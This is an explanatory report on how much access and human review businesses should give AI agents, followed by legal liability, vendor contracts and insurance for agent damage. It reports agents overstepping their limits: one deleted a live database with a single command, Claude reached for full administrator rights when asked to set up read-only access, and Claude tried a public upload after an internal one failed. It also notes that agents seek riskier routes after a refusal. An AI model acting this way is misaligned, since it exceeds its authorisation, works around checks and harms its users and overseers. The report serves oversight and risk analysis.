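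The error rate is the least certain number in this calculation, since hardly any company knows how often its agents will do serious damage. But the company doesn't need to know it precisely. Narrow credentials save $195,000 per destructive error, so they are worth $4,000 a year if the agent makes more than about one such error in 49 years, or one in 490,000 tasks. Giving the agent full access and reviewing every step is worthwhile only if it makes more than 1.1 such errors a year, or about one in 9,000 tasks. Narrow credentials are therefore worthwhile whether the true rate is one in 10,000 tasks or one in 100,000.

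The harm from a leaked health record is also hard to price. Average losses can be low even when a single accident could bankrupt the company, and a buyer facing that risk has reason to spend more on prevention than the average would justify.

### When other people bear the loss

So far the company has paid for all the damage. Suppose instead that three quarters of each loss falls on third parties, such as customers who lose their bookings, and that nobody makes the company compensate them. The company's share of the expected damage with full access is then $25,000 a year, so it gains $5,000 by giving the agent full access and skipping review, although the company and third parties together still lose $70,000.

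In this example, the company would still do better with narrow credentials, which would leave it with a gain of $25,375. Even a company that cares only about its own money should therefore adopt them. If it doesn't, then probably either it hasn't done the calculation or the person who sets up the login isn't held responsible for the accident.

If narrow credentials were more expensive, at $50,000, the company would have no financial reason to buy them. They prevent $97,500 of damage in total, but they reduce the company's own share by only $24,375 a year. When a restriction costs more than it saves the buyer but less than it saves everyone, a buyer can act sensibly in its own financial interest and still give an agent unnecessary autonomy.

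### How often do people catch a dangerous step?

Step-by-step review is worth the effort only if reviewers notice enough bad steps. Anthropic's paid testers stopped far fewer of the dangerous commands than auto mode's automated check, which blocked 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, so having a person review what the check allowed would have added very little.

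Anthropic sells the check, and its testers had little to lose, though they knew they were being evaluated. The commands were also recognisably dangerous, whereas a payment to the wrong supplier is hard to tell from a correct one. The experiment provides little evidence of how well people or the check would catch that kind of error.

Approval rates in ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of individual permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Even a careful user would approve most prompts, because most are for harmless commands. Users may also reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job rather than because it is dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people give more thought to a plan than to each command in a long series.

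Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Kunsman, the Gusto engineer Vorwerck interviewed, reserves manual approval for the work where mistakes do the most damage. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual review works better.

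The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety system flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automatic ones. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged automatic ones would then contain serious harm, and the automated check's advantage would disappear. But an agent that runs longer between interruptions may do more work per session, which would make the comparison unfair to the check. The data are encouraging for the check, but they aren't enough to establish that it caused the difference.

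People did much better in a study by a researcher who doesn't sell agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, where a model approved some actions automatically and sent the rest to the user, people blocked 53.9%. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the user, so this result doesn't show how well an automatic system can block actions by itself.

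Reviewing every step of an agent with full access would be worth its cost if a reviewer in the invented company caught 59.6% of destructive errors. But Yan's conditions were unusually good for reviewers. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, read each action in plain language, and saw an unrequested action more than a third of the time. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had to spot one bad command among many ordinary technical ones. Yan's participants also weren't necessarily looking for harm, since someone who approves an unrequested $12 insurance policy may want it.

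A third group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only 97 of 245 unrequested actions, or about 40%. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They felt as much in control as the other groups did. The study was small and self-funded, and Yan assigned some of this group's members without randomisation, but it suggests to buyers that a policy of asking first protects a company only as well as the person answering judges each request.

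Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were rushed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble between agents and files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had approved everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give them enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

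### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Some researchers think the most autonomous agents are too dangerous to develop for any use. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools and decides when to continue. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

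Mitchell and colleagues are concerned that at the last step, where an agent writes its own code, developers lose control over what it can do. Developers who write every function an agent can use can leave out any that contact outsiders, but an agent that writes its own code can create a way to contact them that nobody foresaw. They also point out that steps that seem safe individually can be harmful together, and that an agent with a person's access can delete files or make purchases without setting off any alarm.

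The researchers based their conclusion on a review of agent products and earlier research, sorting the possible benefits and risks under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They accept that agents can become more helpful and efficient with more autonomy, but they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. As a warning, they cite a 1980 false alarm in which American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The paper doesn't measure how quickly the risks grow, so it can't show that they outweigh the benefits for a particular business.

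The proposal is also unclear about which systems it would forbid. By the short definition in the paper's table, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex would be fully autonomous even if a person approved every command, because they write and run code. Elsewhere, the paper limits the term to systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent that works in an isolated environment and has no credentials for anything outside it. On this reading, the invented company's best arrangement would be acceptable, because the credentials limit what the agent can do even though nobody reviews its steps.

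*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) supports a similar prohibition but defines full autonomy differently, as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. An invoice agent with an administrator's login could do great damage, but it wouldn't be fully autonomous in this sense as long as it only tried to reconcile invoices. The paper also mentions researchers who disagree, including Liu and colleagues (2023), who advocate full autonomy, and Riesen (2022), who makes a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably follow the laws of war.

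*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) replies to Mitchell and colleagues. It calls their concerns genuine but defends agents that stay within the scope their users delegate, prove their identity and have a duty to act in the user's interest. This is a good defense of well-limited agents, but it is less helpful for those that businesses already run on borrowed employee logins, which meet few of these conditions. The paper also cites massive investment in agents as a reason to ask how they should operate rather than whether to build them, but investment shows only that companies will probably build them.

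Other proposals would regulate autonomy by degree. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating how an agent behaves and how much it involves its user. These would help buyers who now rely on the seller's description. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes a limit on the number of consecutive steps an agent may take alone. It assumes that developers can identify and exclude harmful single actions, so that only sequences of actions pose a risk. This is too optimistic for agents with wide access, such as the one at PocketOS that deleted a live database with a single command. A step limit would also interrupt an invoice agent during hundreds of harmless look-ups.

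The case for keeping a person in control is weaker because people are often not good at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), two of whom oppose full autonomy, argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision needs. A person who mostly watches gets less practice at the work, loses track of what the agent is doing and becomes used to agreeing, so she is poorly prepared to take over when something goes wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

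Much of the evidence Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite concerns automation in general or people using chatbots, including an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. An accounts clerk could plausibly lose skills in the same way, but we can't infer how quickly from a study of essay writers. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent acts and asks a person to authorise steps in a plan already under way.

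They conclude that companies should support reviewers better, not remove them. But their argument also makes a nominal human check harder to defend, since a buyer can't claim to have made an agent safe just by giving someone an "approve" button.

### Do people and agents do better together?

Whether a person and an AI do better together than alone depends on the task and on which of them is better at it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. By that comparison, teams did worse at making decisions but better at creating content. Teams outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*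 (2026) describes a case in which an AI system was right 73% of the time, a person 55%, and the two together 69%.

The person in that example presumably overruled the AI too often when it was right. Human review could worsen an agent's results in the same way once the agent has become better than its reviewer. But most of these experiments tested systems that gave advice, not agents that act, and the overall disadvantage for teams disappeared in the experiments from 2022 and 2023.

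More recent work is more favourable to teams of people and agents. The *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) found that such teams outperformed either people or agents alone on data-science problems that required knowledge of a particular field. The agents loaded data and wrote routine code, while people decided which models to compare and how to interpret the results, a role closer to supervising a plan than to approving commands.

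How a team organises its work also matters. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions in which AI stood in for the human team members, reported in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*. Adding a collaborator could make the team perform worse if nobody coordinated the work. Performance improved when the team shared a memory and a designated member had to approve certain actions, most clearly in teams of three. Simulated people don't get bored or rush, so the result is better evidence for clear responsibilities than for approval prompts.

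All of these studies measure how well a team does its task, not how often it causes a disaster. A team could be right less often than an agent alone and still be safer if the person stopped the one action that would have destroyed a database. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) notes that benchmarks still rank agents in isolation, so developers have had little reason to measure what a reviewer adds. A buyer deciding whether to pay for review would need to know how much damage each hour of review prevents, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

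A reviewer who can only refuse actions can still make an agent more dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, and the second route may be worse. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. A person who blocks one step therefore has to watch the next one too, unless the agent's permissions rule out the dangerous alternatives.

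### Which restrictions should come first?

A buyer should usually start with narrow credentials, because they limit what the agent can do even when it makes a bad decision and nobody is watching. Stix and colleagues suggest asking first whether an agent needs a tool or resource at all, then listing everything the agent could do with it, and restricting it as far as possible.

A person should also set up the credentials. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. Gusto sends its agents' tool requests through a central layer that limits their permissions before the automated check runs. At Nuro, engineers block the most dangerous commands completely.

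Narrow access can also save labour. If an agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it can't leave, most of its actions no longer need approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this reduced approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. The saving depends on someone configuring the sandbox correctly. Clicking "always allow" also reduces prompts, but by giving the agent more freedom.

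Limited credentials can't prevent every accident, because an agent needs some power to do its job. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. The next priority is therefore to make the agent's actions reversible. For example, instead of deleting a file, the invoice agent can move it to a folder that keeps it for 30 days. A buyer can also keep backups that the agent's login can't access. Nobody has to catch the error in advance, but someone has to notice it while it can still be undone. These measures can't undo a leak of a supplier's bank details, so the buyer still needs to limit what the agent may read or send.

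Reviewing plans comes third. One plan takes less time to read than a hundred commands, and people seem more willing to reject it. A clerk who sees that an agent intends to contact 40 suppliers about differences of a few cents could stop it before it starts. But the agent may depart from its plan when something unexpected happens. The PocketOS deletion was a response to a login problem, so it probably wouldn't have appeared in any plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a reliable guide to what an agent will do. They suggest that the agent also finish a complete unit of work and present all its changes together for review, which suits the invoice agent well as long as the changes are reversible.

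Reviewing every step should be the last choice as a general policy, because it costs the most and depends on attention that people can't sustain. It is still worth doing for a few actions that are both serious and irreversible, such as changing a supplier's bank details or sending a large payment. Kunsman, who knows the system at Gusto, applies the same test when he weighs the time he saves against the mistakes the agent could reasonably make and "how catastrophic that would be". Tomašev and colleagues add that close monitoring can make an agent more expensive than a person on high-stakes work, in which case the buyer should leave the task with an employee.

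An automated check can review the routine steps that nobody would read carefully. In the invented company, a check that caught 89% of destructive errors would prevent $89,000 of damage a year if the agent had full access, but only $2,225 if its credentials were narrow. The check is worth adding if it is cheap, but it is a poor reason to leave an agent with an administrator's login. Buyers also have limited influence over such checks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer only a choice between constant prompts and an automated reviewer that users can barely control. Anthropic does let companies add actions that its check must always refuse.

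A company that relies on human reviewers has to give them a fair chance of catching errors. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice at doing the work without AI. They also advise against choosing a reviewer who benefits when the agent's work goes through, which would rule out a clerk with a monthly target for closed invoices. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer finds them, though they warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results. Planting errors would let the company measure how many its own reviewer catches, a figure that the cost test needs and that published studies can't provide. If a manufacturer planted 50 false invoices over a year and its reviewer found seven, it would know that the reviewer was catching about 14% of such errors and that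 it should spend the money it spends on review on something else.

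## Who is legally liable when a deployed agent causes damage?

An AI agent isn't a legal person and owns nothing, so someone harmed by one has to sue a company. The victim might argue that the company was careless (negligence), that it is responsible for the agent as an employer is for an employee (vicarious liability), that it sold a defective product (product liability) or that it broke a contract. The buyer is usually the easiest to sue, since it dealt with the victim and chose the agent's permissions. The agent's maker and the lab behind the model can also be liable, but contracts and the limits of product law protect them from many claims by businesses.

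### Negligence and the Learned Hand formula

In a negligence case, the victim has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The committee's economic reason for the rule is that companies will spend more on preventing harm if they may have to pay for it.

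Judge Learned Hand gave "reasonable care" a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the employee who should have been aboard was ashore. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). A defendant is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L.

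For the invented company whose agent does 10,000 tasks a year, narrow credentials would cost $4,000 (B) and prevent an expected $97,500 in damage (P × L). The company would therefore be negligent to leave the agent with full access. It would not be negligent to skip step-by-step review if its reviewer caught as few errors as Anthropic's paid testers did, because the review would then cost more than the damage it prevented.

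L includes losses to other people, which matters most when a precaution is expensive. Even if narrow credentials cost $50,000 and most of the damage fell on customers, the company would be negligent not to use them, because they would prevent $97,500 in expected losses. If the customers could sue and recover their losses in full, the company would save the whole $97,500 by narrowing the credentials, so its own interest would match everyone's.

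Courts rarely do this arithmetic. A jury usually decides what a reasonable company would have done, and by then the accident has made the danger look more obvious than it did before. But the formula shows which evidence would help a victim most, such as a setting the buyer could easily have used but ignored.

A buyer can't escape liability by showing that other companies are just as careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most other tugs had none either. He reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Only about a third of the companies in Enterprise Management Associates' survey gave their agents least-privilege access, so the same reasoning could apply to many of the others.

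Causation is harder for the victim to prove. The victim has to show both that the agent's access was too wide and that narrower access would have prevented the loss. At PocketOS, for example, some narrower tokens would not have saved the live database. A company without good logs may also be unable to establish which credential its agent used, and then the victim may not be able to either.

### Is an agent like an employee?

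An employer is liable for harm its employees carelessly cause at work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them well. If a manufacturer's clerk carelessly sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the supplier doesn't need to prove that the manufacturer's management was at fault. A similar rule for AI agents would spare victims from having to work out which setting was wrong.

Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrongs, but it fits software poorly because software owes nobody a duty of care and can't commit a legal wrong. (In law, an "agent" is normally a person or company that acts for another, so the industry's use of the word doesn't make software a legal agent.) A court could ask whether a competent clerk would have made the same mistake, but agents make different mistakes from people. For example, an agent might match thousands of invoices more accurately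 than any clerk and then delete the ledger. It is also unclear who the employer would be when one company trained the model, another built the software around it and a third gave the agent its task.

Some scholars want to extend the rule anyway. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites an article by Anat Lior that compares AI with employees for liability purposes and one by Mihailis Diamantis that proposes a "labor model" of corporate liability for algorithms. For now, a victim will usually do better to argue that the buyer itself was careless.

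### Can a company blame the AI?

The best-known ruling on this question, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involves a chatbot. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, and Air Canada's chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after the flight. The airline required passengers to apply before the flight and refused him a refund. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages because the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

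According to the tribunal's decision, quoted by Low (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal concluded that this "in effect" treated the chatbot as a separate entity, and called the idea remarkable. People often attribute the separate-entity claim to the airline itself, and the California committee repeats a press report that does so. In the tribunal's view, the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the website.

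Low, writing to a mailing list of academic lawyers, thinks the ruling must be right and that a company may use any technology it likes to make statements but should expect to be liable for false ones. Steve Hedley, who started the discussion, considered it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the ruling as an incremental step, since earlier cases had already held companies liable for automated tools that followed a fixed program. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and an agent that deletes data raises harder questions than a chatbot that gives a customer wrong information. The ruling also leaves room for a contractual defence, as Air Canada's failed partly because the airline described its terms without giving the tribunal a copy.

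Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law therefore covers labs, agent makers and buyers. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it narrow but targeted.

The law removes a defence that, as far as the Senate committee knew, no defendant had used successfully. The victim still has to prove every part of the claim, so the law doesn't make anyone automatically liable. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, feared that it would stop companies from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The enacted law expressly allows evidence about all three.

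The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) points out that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee, so courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeability and blame. A buyer can't use the defense that the agent acted by itself, but it can make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen the damage. That argument is weak when an agent with an administrator's login deletes something. The buyer may not have foreseen the agent's exact reasoning, but it could have foreseen that an agent able to delete the database might one day do so, especially after the accidents of 2025 and 2026. The argument is stronger when an agent causes harm through a series of individually harmless steps.

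Courts have so far issued few rulings on agents that take actions, and one from March 2026 concerns access rather than damage. A federal judge in California issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent that shops on Amazon through a customer's account. The judge found that Amazon was likely to show that the agent had the customer's permission but not Amazon's. Perplexity appealed. If other courts agree, a buyer that lets an agent use the buyer's login to a supplier's portal may also need the supplier's permission for the agent's access to be lawful.

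Software makers can also face direct claims over decisions their customers delegated to them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that a job applicant could sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening software. This was an early ruling under discrimination law and did not find that Workday had discriminated, but it suggests that a supplier may still be liable when the buyer is responsible.

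### Who could have prevented the accident most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law generally place a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. This gives that party a reason to prevent such accidents. The rule can apply even when no one was malicious or unusually careless.

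For agents, the cheapest avoider depends on the accident. Suppose a cloud provider with 10,000 business customers could add a 48-hour delay before any deletion for $500,000, or $50 per customer, while each customer would pay $4,000 to set up and maintain narrow credentials. The provider would then be the cheapest avoider of accidental deletions. But the delay can't stop an agent from emailing a supplier's bank details to a stranger, and only the buyer knows whether the agent needs to send email.

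Comparative fault can give both buyers and suppliers an incentive to prevent damage, because it lets a court divide the damages according to each party's share of the fault. Buyers would have less reason to limit their agents' access if only the maker or provider were liable, and suppliers would have less reason to offer tokens with narrow permissions, safe defaults and a way to undo mistakes if only the buyer were. A court might assign 60% of the damages to a buyer that left a powerful token on an agent's computer and 40% to the provider that issued it with hidden permissions.

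Even when negligence law works perfectly, a company that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that remain, so it has no reason to run fewer agents or to keep a risky task with an employee. Strict liability, which would make the company pay regardless of fault, would give it a reason to do so, but would also make useful agents more expensive. Victims who knew they would be fully compensated might also take less care to back up their own data.

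Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, instead places responsibility at the end of the supply chain. Burgess starts from the principle that no independent party can make promises on behalf of another, and argues that the party receiving a service can always refuse it, check it or arrange an alternative. Responsibility therefore moves downstream from the model to the agent, then to the agent's owner and user. Burgess also argues that a user who accepts a supplier's terms takes over responsibility for safe use, except for serious bugs.

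This is a theory of responsibility, not a description of the law. It explains why a buyer can't just blame the lab, but the last party to accept a service may know the least about it. A small firm can refuse an agent, but it can't inspect the model or redesign the cloud provider's tokens. The terms it accepted don't bind its customers, who accepted nothing from the lab. Burgess allows that negligence in offering or accepting a service could change how blame is divided.

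### Defective products

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The victim has to prove only the defect, the damage and the connection between them. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) calls liability without fault the only adequate way to deal with the risks of modern technology. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product.

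The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies no-fault liability to all movable goods, including software (Council of the European Union, 2024). It covers software as a service and AI systems, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A victim could therefore sue the maker of an agent, and also the lab that developed the agent's model if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. The previous rules continue to apply to earlier products.

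The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant documents, and it can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the people the directive protects.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, however, not companies. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination on their own. If a defective agent wipes a photographer's family pictures, she may have a claim against its maker, but she has none under the directive for wedding pictures she took for a client. A supplier that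 an invoice agent fails to pay has no claim under it either.

The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software that its developer supplies non-commercially, such as an agent like OpenClaw when a volunteer gives it away. A company that builds such software into a product and sells it can still be liable as the manufacturer. A buyer that substantially modifies an agent and supplies the result to its own customers may also be liable as a manufacturer. A company that only runs the agent in its own accounts department isn't a manufacturer, so claims against it depend on fault or contract.

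The European Commission proposed a second directive to make it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, including claims against businesses that use it, but withdrew it in 2025. Data protection law fills part of the gap by letting people whose personal data leaks claim compensation from the company that decided how to use the data, usually the buyer. Leaks are a serious risk when agents inherit employees' logins. In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026), a health-care professional said that someone without access to patient records could obtain them by using an agent that a colleague with access had built.

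American courts are still deciding when software counts as a product. Even if it does, many states don't allow claims in negligence or product liability for purely financial losses. In 2019, California's Supreme Court applied such a limit to local businesses that lost income after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. The gas company may well have been careless, but the court refused to compensate the businesses because they had suffered no injury or property damage. Most losses from office agents are also purely financial, so a victim in these states needs a contract with somebody to recover them.

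### Duties before anything goes wrong

The EU AI Act regulates companies before harm occurs and doesn't itself provide compensation for victims. The main duties it places on buyers apply only to "high-risk" systems, including those in sensitive areas such as education and employment. A company using one must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to supervise it, monitor how it operates, keep its logs for at least six months, and stop using it if it appears dangerous. Regulators can fine a company that breaks these duties. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

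The EU has postponed these duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse and colleagues note. They explain that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones. An ordinary invoice agent probably isn't high-risk, even with an administrator's login, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, not their access. If the manufacturer used the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent would become high-risk, and the manufacturer might take on the heavier duties of a provider because it had changed the agent's purpose.

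Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act assumes a stable system and a clear division of roles, while an agent's behaviour depends on tools and data that different companies supply. The buyer has to supervise the agent but may not receive the information it needs from the provider. A buyer could therefore follow the instructions it was given and still run an agent that nobody had properly assessed in the setting where it is used.

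Singapore's guidance addresses buyers more directly. The country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January and released a new version in May. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them, according to the responsible ministry's launch statement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* stresses that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

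Under the framework, these organisations should apply least privilege and enforce it through access controls instead of prompts. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and its permissions should expire. Employees shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA recognises that people can't continuously watch every agent in a large organisation, and recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It gives the example of Dayos, which divides support tickets into three tiers. Its agent resolves the easiest 60% alone, since it can reverse all of those actions, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's fixes for another 30%, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes.

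IMDA also expects buyers to deal with their suppliers' weaknesses. A buyer should ask for narrowly scoped keys, a separate identity for each agent and logs of its actions. If the supplier can't provide them, the buyer should consider another product or give the agent less to do. The buyer should also use the contract to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection, and reconsider the deployment if the contract leaves gaps.

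This also applies when a buyer blames a provider for access tokens that grant overly broad permissions, though a small company may have few alternatives. Although the framework is voluntary, a victim could cite it in court as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. A victim could use OWASP's list and the agent maker's own security instructions in the same way.

### What the labs' contracts say

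The contract between a buyer and its supplier determines how they divide a loss. Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 leave the customer to evaluate whether the model's output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The terms exclude liability for lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses, and cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's standard business terms from the same year have a similar cap and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits.

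Both labs promise to defend business customers against certain claims, mainly about intellectual property. If a publisher sues a customer for copyright infringement over the model's output, the lab may pay. The promise doesn't cover a customer whose agent deletes a database or pays the wrong supplier. Customers also have to protect the lab against some claims that arise from their data or from use that breaks the terms, so a buyer that ignores the lab's usage rules could end up paying for the lab's defence as well as its own.

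A liability cap based on fees gives large customers much more protection than small ones. Among customers that pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, the average one would have a standard cap of about $2.2 million. A firm that pays $1,000 a month can recover at most $12,000, although its agent may be able to do just as much damage. Large customers can also negotiate better terms, while small firms usually accept the standard ones.

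Labs have a reasonable argument for these limits. Buyers know which databases they have connected and can restrict the agent's access to them, while the lab doesn't know what is connected. A lab also can't charge a few cents per request if each request might lead to a million-dollar claim. The argument is much weaker when the fault lies in the model or in a safeguard that the lab advertised, because buyers can't inspect either.

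The caps don't bind people outside the contract. A patient injured by an agent's mistake can sue the lab or the agent's maker regardless of any contract between the lab and the hospital. Courts in many countries also refuse to enforce the caps against consumers or in cases of gross negligence. But a business customer that loses only money often has a claim only against the company it paid.

### Insurers start to exclude AI

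A buyer's insurance may not cover the rest. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. The broadest lets an insurer refuse general liability claims for injury or damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a wider exclusion that would apply to almost any use of AI, for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes.

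The AI exclusion in general liability policies may matter less for office agents than it seems to. Those policies mostly cover bodily injury and damage to physical property, and they usually don't treat electronic data as property. A company whose agent wipes its customers' bookings would claim first on its cyber or professional liability policy, so an AI exclusion there would be worse. Even without one, cyber insurance may cover an attack but not data that the company's own agent deletes using a valid password.

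Some insurers see a new market instead. Armilla, for instance, has sold cover through Lloyd's of London since 2025 for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. Insurers could make buyers more careful by charging less for an agent with narrow credentials and separate backups, much as they charge less for a building with sprinklers. To set these prices well, they would need reliable figures on how often agents cause damage, which nobody has yet.

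### When a small buyer's customers lose money

Imagine a small software company that manages bookings for 50 car-rental firms. Its agent deletes the bookings, and each firm loses $10,000 in business over a weekend, for a total of $500,000. The company's contract limits its liability to a year's fees, or $3,000 per firm. The company paid a lab $12,000 over the year. Suppose the firms prove their case, the court enforces both caps, and the lab was also at fault and owes the full amount under its cap. No insurance applies.

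| Who bears the loss | If the company can pay | If the company has only $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 rental firms | $350,000 | $428,000 |
| The software company | $138,000 | $60,000 |
| The lab | $12,000 | $12,000 |

The firms bear 70% of the loss even though they win in court, and 86% if the company runs out of money. The lab's share could also fall to zero, because its contract excludes lost profits and lost data. The firms could try to sue the lab directly, but their losses are purely financial, and the EU directive doesn't protect companies.

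Liability would be very different if the same mistake had injured someone. If a customer were hurt driving a car with faulty brakes because its maintenance record had been deleted, the customer could sue the software company for negligence, and neither cap would limit the claim. In the EU, the customer might also have a claim against the agent's maker without having to prove carelessness.

Before they signed, the rental firms could have asked for a higher cap, proof of insurance or a daily copy of their bookings. The copy would probably have been the easiest to get. But a firm can bargain over an agent's risks only if it knows its supplier uses one.

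## Is the buyer morally to blame for an accident?

When an AI agent does damage, the buyer usually deserves some blame if it gave the agent access the work didn't need and knew of the danger or could easily have found out. How much blame it deserves depends on its expertise, the warnings it received and the people it exposed to the risk. The law doesn't settle the moral question, because a court can make a company pay when nobody there behaved badly, and a contract can protect a company that was careless.

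### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing repair

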